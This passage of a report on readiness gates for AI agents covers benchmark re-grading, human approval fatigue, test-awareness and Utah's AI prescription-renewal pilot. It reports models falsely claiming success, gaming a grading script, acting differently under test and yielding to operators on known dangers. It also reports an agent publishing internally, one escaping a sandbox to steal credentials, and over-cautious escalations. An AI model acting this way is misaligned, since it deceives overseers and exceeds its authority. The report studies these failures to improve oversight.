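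| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 84 | 34 | 31 | 7 | 20 | 19 |

Only 23% of the passes cleared all four checks. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did, and the rest failed mainly because of instability.

Two models with nearly equal scores worked very differently. On the 97 tasks the researchers could re-grade, Opus 5 had 24 passes and GPT-5.6 Sol had 23, but Opus 5 gave answers with no traceable work behind them on 10% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a value it should have computed but had copied from the instructions. When it repeated the task five times, it got full marks three times and zero twice.

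Every configuration also reported success on tasks it had failed, from 17 of the 97 for Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's false reports were overstatements, such as a claim that every check had passed when its own figures fell short. Between 18% and 46% of the repeated tasks changed band over the five runs, depending on the configuration. Sonnet had the highest rate, but its rate was 25% in a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, so five runs measure stability only roughly.

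The share of passes that were sound is probably higher than 23%. Ten of the 84 failed re-grading only because nobody could run the grading code again, and a few left no values to trace. But the tracing check misses some invented answers. When the researchers planted correct values in runs that the check had cleared, it caught 36 of 38 that had no source and only 2 of 45 that a program in the run had written out.

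For the shop, unearned passes inflate the count of clean trials. If its agent passes 59 sandbox cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%. If similar checks confirm only 13 of those passes and the shop discards the rest, the bound rises to 21%. The shop can avoid most of this inflation by taking the result from the payment system and counting a refund as a clean trial only if the log shows that the agent opened the order and the photograph before paying.

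### Approval mistaken for correctness

Live work rarely comes with an answer key, so firms rely on people's judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. GitLab advises firms to track how often people accept an agent's output before they give it more autonomy. But the acceptance rate also measures how readily reviewers agree. If reviewers never reject correct work, then

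acceptance rate = 1 − f × d

where f is the agent's failure rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. An agent can therefore reach 95% acceptance by making few mistakes or by having reviewers who miss them.

Recent measurements of d are low. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Through a research vendor, the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built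 Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in people blocking few of them. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful.

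*Looks Fine to Me*, an academic study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), reports a higher catch rate in a different kind of review. In the study, 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the visible tests did not reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a catch rate measured on one kind of error is a poor guide to the rate on another.

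People also approve actions that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the assigned task, or 40%. They allowed 88% of the calls to an airport to confirm a flight and 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome the call.

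Writing standing rules in advance did not make another group in that study stricter supervisors. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came back to them for approval.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so reviewers in a real workplace may do better or worse. The rates still show that a 95% acceptance rate can be weak evidence of an agent's competence.

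| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest failure rate that still gives 95% acceptance |
|---|---|
| 80%, as assumed for the shop | 6% |
| 39%, as for the hidden defects | 13% |
| 13.6%, as for the dangerous commands | 37% |
| 5%, as after 50 requests | 100% |

A long run of approvals can overstate an agent's competence when reviewers miss errors. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong has a 0.2% chance of getting 59 in a row right. If its reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, it has a 45% chance of getting 59 approvals in a row.

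People approve out of habit and to keep work moving as well as from fatigue, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, and neither of these additional reasons shows growing trust in the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The Basware executive argues in TechRadar that someone who gets a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime is only clicking through them. The executive would give reviewers the reason for each escalation, enough time to read it and the freedom to refuse.

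### Second reviews of a sample

A shop can measure how much its reviewers miss by having a second person recheck some of the refunds they approved. Suppose reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 proposed refunds and correctly reject the other 30. The second person rechecks 100 randomly chosen approvals and finds eight wrong.

At that rate, about 78 of the 970 approved refunds were wrong. With the 30 rejected ones, that makes about 108 errors, a failure rate of 10.8% instead of the 3% calculated from rejections alone. The first reviewers caught only about 28% of the errors. Because the sample is small, the share of wrong refunds among those approved could be from 3.5% to 15.2%. At the upper end, the agent's failure rate would be almost 18%, which is the figure to use when setting its level.

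The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, so the shop should mix some rejected refunds into the sample. The shop should also give the second reviewer evidence that the first one lacked, such as the courier's damage report or a later complaint. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who missed defects often ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, so a second person who repeats the first review will probably repeat its mistakes.

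Second reviewers miss errors too, so the result is a minimum unless the shop corrects for this. Staff can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting refunds with known errors among the cases. If the second reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, the eight real errors the reviewer found suggest a true total of about ten.

The timing of feedback may affect this measurement. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, but a visible failure seems to sharpen attention only briefly. A shop that reveals each planted error immediately may measure its reviewers at their most alert. Reporting the results once a week would give a more typical figure.

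### Averages that hide a weakness

Even a correct score can mislead if it averages over very different situations. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, gave six models harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hidden danger. For example, a robot is told to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose the harmful action in 14% of episodes when they only said in a chat what a robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm.

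Neither average describes the individual models well. The three open-weight models acted unsafely in 80% to 90% of the simulated episodes, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's unsafe rate rose from 2% in chat, where it was as safe as the GPT models, to 80% in the simulator. A rating based on chat tests would have cleared it for tasks it performs unsafely.

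The same thing can happen within one job. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 claims are fraudulent, an agent that pays 15 of them and makes ten mistakes on honest claims is still 97.5% accurate. The remedy is to set a minimum score for each dangerous category, as Amazon Web Services does for safety, and to test the agent in the setting where it will work.

### Raters who gain from a high rating

The people who know an agent best often gain from rating it highly. A vendor wants to sell the agent, and the manager who bought it has to show a return. The Cloud Security Alliance's promotion gates depend partly on the business owner's sign-off. GitLab advises that once a step meets its threshold, reviewers should regularly ask why the agent does not yet have more autonomy. That helps a firm drop pointless reviews, but it also means that anyone who wants to keep the agent restricted has to justify it.

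A rating can be too high without anyone lying. Suppose a vendor tests an agent with a true success rate of 85% on 20 cases. The agent has an 18% chance of scoring at least 95%. If the vendor runs the test five times and publishes the best result, the chance rises to 62%. Buyers should therefore ask for the number of runs as well as the score.

The usual remedy is to have someone else do the testing. FedScoop's article recommends independent evaluation before a government agent gets the highest authority. Tests that the developer cannot see also help, because nobody can tune an agent to them. Anthropic strengthened its automated permission check with help from the safety company Apollo Research, which shared some synthetic attacks and held others back. The improved check caught about half of the hidden attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version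 had caught. This is better evidence than a vendor's own test, although Anthropic still published the result. A small shop could ask its accountant, who gains nothing if the agent gets more authority, to keep the test cases and sign the rating.

### Models that adapt to tests and graders

Rating an agent from a test means assuming that it would behave the same way in real work. But models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

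A model may recognise a test without acting differently in it. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests, but with only 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. They may therefore have been reacting to any hint that the answer mattered. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The evidence is mixed, but it is a good reason to make tests look like ordinary work.

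OpenAI does this by having a new model write the next reply in real past conversations with its predecessor (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The new model classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did conversations in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially after release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst estimate was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The shop could replay last month's complaints instead of inventing customers, but it would still need to check a sample of refunds after promotion.

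Training can also teach a model to aim for a good mark instead of good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and another on documents saying that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. In a late version, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

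Those rates do not carry over to released models, which also go through safety training, but they show that good marks may depend on what a model believes its grader wants. In another case, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. Testers should keep the scoring rules out of the agent's reach and judge it partly on results that arrive later, such as complaints and bank records.

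### When a capable agent exceeds its limits

Even a rating that avoids all these errors may show only that the agent can do the job, not that it will stay within its instructions. In 73% of the unsafe episodes in Alt's study, the model pointed out the danger and then acted anyway. Models that first refused also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat, although the operator told them nothing new about the hazard.

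A record of past work shows how an agent behaves only in situations it has already met, and most refunds give it no reason to exceed its limits. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to post an internal report on a public code-sharing site because its upload to a company drive had failed. If an obstacle like that comes up once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 74% chance that it never came up in 299 clean trials. A shop can test for this by blocking the normal route in a sandbox and checking whether the agent stops and asks. In July 2026, according to FedScoop, an agent in an internal test of hacking ability escaped its test environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and stole credentials, showing high capability but acting without authority.

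Supporters of gates can reply that a gate is only one of several safeguards. FedScoop's article combines its authority levels with isolation, constant monitoring, quick credential withdrawal and rehearsed incident response. Those measures limit the damage if an agent with a good record misbehaves.

This reply is persuasive only if the safeguards do not all miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have stopped only six of those, leaving 110 that got past both. Had the testers caught these commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 17. A second layer of judgement may therefore add less than its own catch rate suggests. Limits that need no judgement, such as a cap on each refund or a 30-day delay before a deletion, still work when the agent, the automated check and the reviewer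 have all misread the same request.

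## What has happened where readiness gates were used

Utah has used a readiness gate with real patients since around the start of 2026. An AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions, and the company's agreement with the state reduces doctors' checks in stages as the evidence builds up. The state has published the agreement, some early results and much of the dispute about them.

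### What Doctronic's AI may do

State law normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a prescription. Under a 2024 law, the state's AI policy office can agree with a profession's regulator to set such a rule aside for one company for a limited time, so that the state can learn from the result. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal has five steps:

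1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the old label or pill bottle, and the AI matches the name and the drug.
3. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works.
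5. The AI either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It works from a fixed list of about 190 drugs, which excludes injections. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. A good record gives the AI more autonomy within these limits but does not loosen them.

Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed since the last visit. The state was right to require supervised trials on renewals as well.

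### The three phases

| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no scores it must reach. Phase one measures the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The state decides whether to move to the next phase and can end the agreement at any time.

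Doctronic has described a less demanding phase two than the agreement does. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from August 2026, the company plans to check a 10% sample, which would be about 100 reviews for 1,000 patients with one renewal each. If doctors found no failures in those 100, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.0%, compared with 0.3% if they reviewed all 1,000 and found none.

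### What the 250 cases count

Early accounts differed on the threshold for phase two. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on a Politico report, put it at the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Healthesystems put it at the first 250 patients overall. The signed agreement supports Healthesystems' version, since it refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system".

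The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after doctors have reviewed and Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each advance. It gives no date for the change.

The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, 250 patients who mostly needed blood-pressure tablets could have ended advance review for antidepressants and blood thinners too. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the new rule's groups are these classes, they need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total, and the less common classes could stay in phase one for a long time.

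Two weaknesses remain. The count now covers prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic says many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Renewals for one patient share a medical history, so they are not independent trials. A group can also mix drugs with very different risks. The original list put flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, in the same class as common blood-pressure tablets.

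### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. This table shows the published percentages as outcomes per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second thought the renewal appropriate | 43 |
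| Renew | Neither doctor thought the renewal appropriate yet | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Doctors judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind these percentages, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

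The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could turn an objection into an approval but never the reverse. A fair measure would also have second doctors review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, the AI and the doctor would probably both approve the renewal and the case would count as agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a reasonable response to the criticism that 91% is low, because doctors often disagree, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right.

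The results are far from the clean record that 250 cases could in theory provide. Suppose the percentages came from exactly 250 recommended renewals.

| Result in 250 renewals | Upper bound on the rate of objections |
|---|---|
| No objections | 1.2% |
| 8 objections, close to the 97% figure | 5.7% |
| 23 objections, close to the 91% figure | 12.8% |

If doctors reject 3% of an AI's renewals, the chance of 250 in a row without a rejection is about one in 2,000. Utah can't expect that from a system with this record, so it has to decide how many objections it will accept and how serious they may be, neither of which the agreement specifies.

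The doctors' objections in 9% of cases do not necessarily indicate harm, since in most of those cases the doctor wanted something like a laboratory result before deciding. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded its disagreements with doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". These results are encouraging, but a sample of 250 renewals could easily miss rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such case in 250.

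The ordinary cases also provide little evidence about deliberate misuse. An outside team that attacked the system found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards still protect typical users and that fixed blocks prevent the release of controlled drugs. It has also started an independent evaluation and outside checks of the data Doctronic reports.

### The medical board's objections

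On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that every refill is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a new drug interaction or stop a drug that no longer helps. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on poor treatment for months or years.

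The state refused the next day. Its response, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and prompted many changes, and it invited the board to review the data. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

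The state's answer is convincing for phase one but not for the later phases. In phase two, a patient can collect the drug before any doctor has looked at the case. The evidence for allowing this would be the agreement rate from phase one, which cannot reveal problems that neither the AI nor the reviewers could see.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) discusses the information that Doctronic's AI lacks. The AI has records of what pharmacies dispensed and what the patient tells it, but it does not reliably receive laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital notes recording that a doctor has stopped the drug. The office conceded that this missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what the AI does.

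The office nevertheless decided not to require access to a full health record for renewals. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refill requests in batches with little review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

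The argument shows that the AI may be no worse informed than a hurried doctor, but not that patients do equally well. The office warned that its comparisons were imperfect, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them.

The memorandum also proposed stricter terms for particular drugs. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding and refer the case to a doctor if the patient reported any. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and the patient would see a physician at around day 90. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The original list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the first vetting was probably too lenient. Utah has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in headache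 medicine, from the list.

Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and that every prescription must carry a licensed physician's name.

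### Tuning the system after the results

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, now that it knows in which cases doctors found the system overly cautious. This would help patients, since 87 of every 1,000 requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. But the system would then no longer be configured as it was in the reviewed cases.

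Loosening the escalation setting would affect the cases where the AI's judgement is least certain. The AI cannot tell in advance which of its 280 escalations per 1,000 requests are unnecessary. If a looser setting let 100 of them through without review at random, about 69 would be cases that doctors had wanted to see. A well-designed change would do better than random, but measuring how much better would require new reviewed cases.

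The agreement does not restart the count when Doctronic changes its system, even though the company proposes to update it regularly and train the AI on clinical outcomes. In a JAMA Health Forum commentary summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of such "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original received. The office has said that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. It could also require a new set of reviewed cases after any change to the escalation rules.

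### Where the pilot stands

The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). January headlines about an AI that renews prescriptions without doctors were therefore premature.

The agreement's 12 months ended in late October, and the office says that renewal is not automatic and that it must decide whether to continue. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme, but did not mention an extension or a second phase.

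Keeping the AI under full review for so long suggests that the gate isn't just a formality, but it also means the pilot has produced no evidence about what happens when advance review stops. The office has said that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it scheduled most measurements of patient outcomes for the later phases.

### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has applied the same method to other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements Utah announced on 5 October. August AI renews existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness plans pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's may start a treatment, but it can prescribe only eight drugs.

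Nolla's gate also starts with review before the prescription goes out, for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly after the AI has sent them, and from then on checks at least 10% each month. The standards are more explicit than Doctronic's:

- In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription.
- To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and must not have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the request or hand it over.
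- A serious adverse event or critical system failure immediately returns every case to advance review.

The last rule makes demotion automatic, and the phases in Doctronic's agreement have no such rule. The medical board also had more influence this time. Nolla met with the board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

Whether Doctronic's AI would pass a 95% rule depends on how approvals are counted. It would fail if only the first doctors' approvals counted (91%) and pass if approval by either of two doctors was enough (97%). The number of cases matters too. The office refers to "hundreds of cases", but if it judged Nolla on its first 100 patients alone, an AI that physicians agree with 92% of the time would have an 18% chance of reaching 95% in that sample.

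Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in Health Affairs that AI tools that work like clinicians need a common standard of readiness for practice. Because there isn't one yet, Utah could use separate agreements and correct the design of its first in the next. But patients in two Utah pilots now depend on different rules about how much evidence is enough.

### Driverless cars in California

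California has used staged permission for driverless cars for much longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. Rules the department proposed in April 2025 set a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

A mileage requirement is similar to a required number of clean trials. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a certain kind of crash, the upper bound on its rate is one such crash per 16,700 miles. This is useful evidence about minor collisions but says very little about deaths, since US roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need more than 200 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe as average. The permits therefore have to rely on other evidence about the worst outcomes, as Utah does by banning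 controlled drugs outright.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, held California's permit for public deployment in October 2023, when one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Passing each stage had not prevented the injury, but the permit system let the department suspend Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. The department also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Any gate that relies on the operator's own reports, as Utah's did in its first five months, is vulnerable to such misrepresentation.

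### Whether gates reduce harm

None of these cases compares harm with and without a readiness gate, and neither does GitLab's advice or the Cloud Security Alliance's healthcare example. The experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer, but the gates they tested did not depend on the agent's track record.

Utah's phase one gives a rough idea of how often review catches a problem. For every 1,000 requests, doctors checked 720 recommended renewals and objected to 65, and a second doctor upheld 22 of those objections. So between one review in 33 and one in 11 led to a justified delay, depending on which doctor was right. Nobody has reported how many of those patients would have been harmed without the delay, or how many bad renewals the doctors missed.

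A full comparison would also have to count the harm when a cautious gate delays treatment, such as by keeping someone from a blood-pressure drug for two weeks, as well as the harm from wrong renewals. Utah's memorandum cites estimates that link about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The office also notes that people who choose to use the AI may differ from other patients, so comparing them with patients at an ordinary clinic could mislead.

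Utah could avoid that problem in phase two by choosing at random which renewals a doctor checks in advance. But serious harm is probably rare, so the trial would have to be large. If renewals seriously harmed two patients in 1,000 without an advance check and one in 1,000 with one, the state would need about 23,500 renewals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original phase two covers only 1,000 patients. A much smaller study could measure how often independent doctors, given the full health records of a random sample of patients, would have refused a renewal that the AI and Doctronic's reviewers had both approved.
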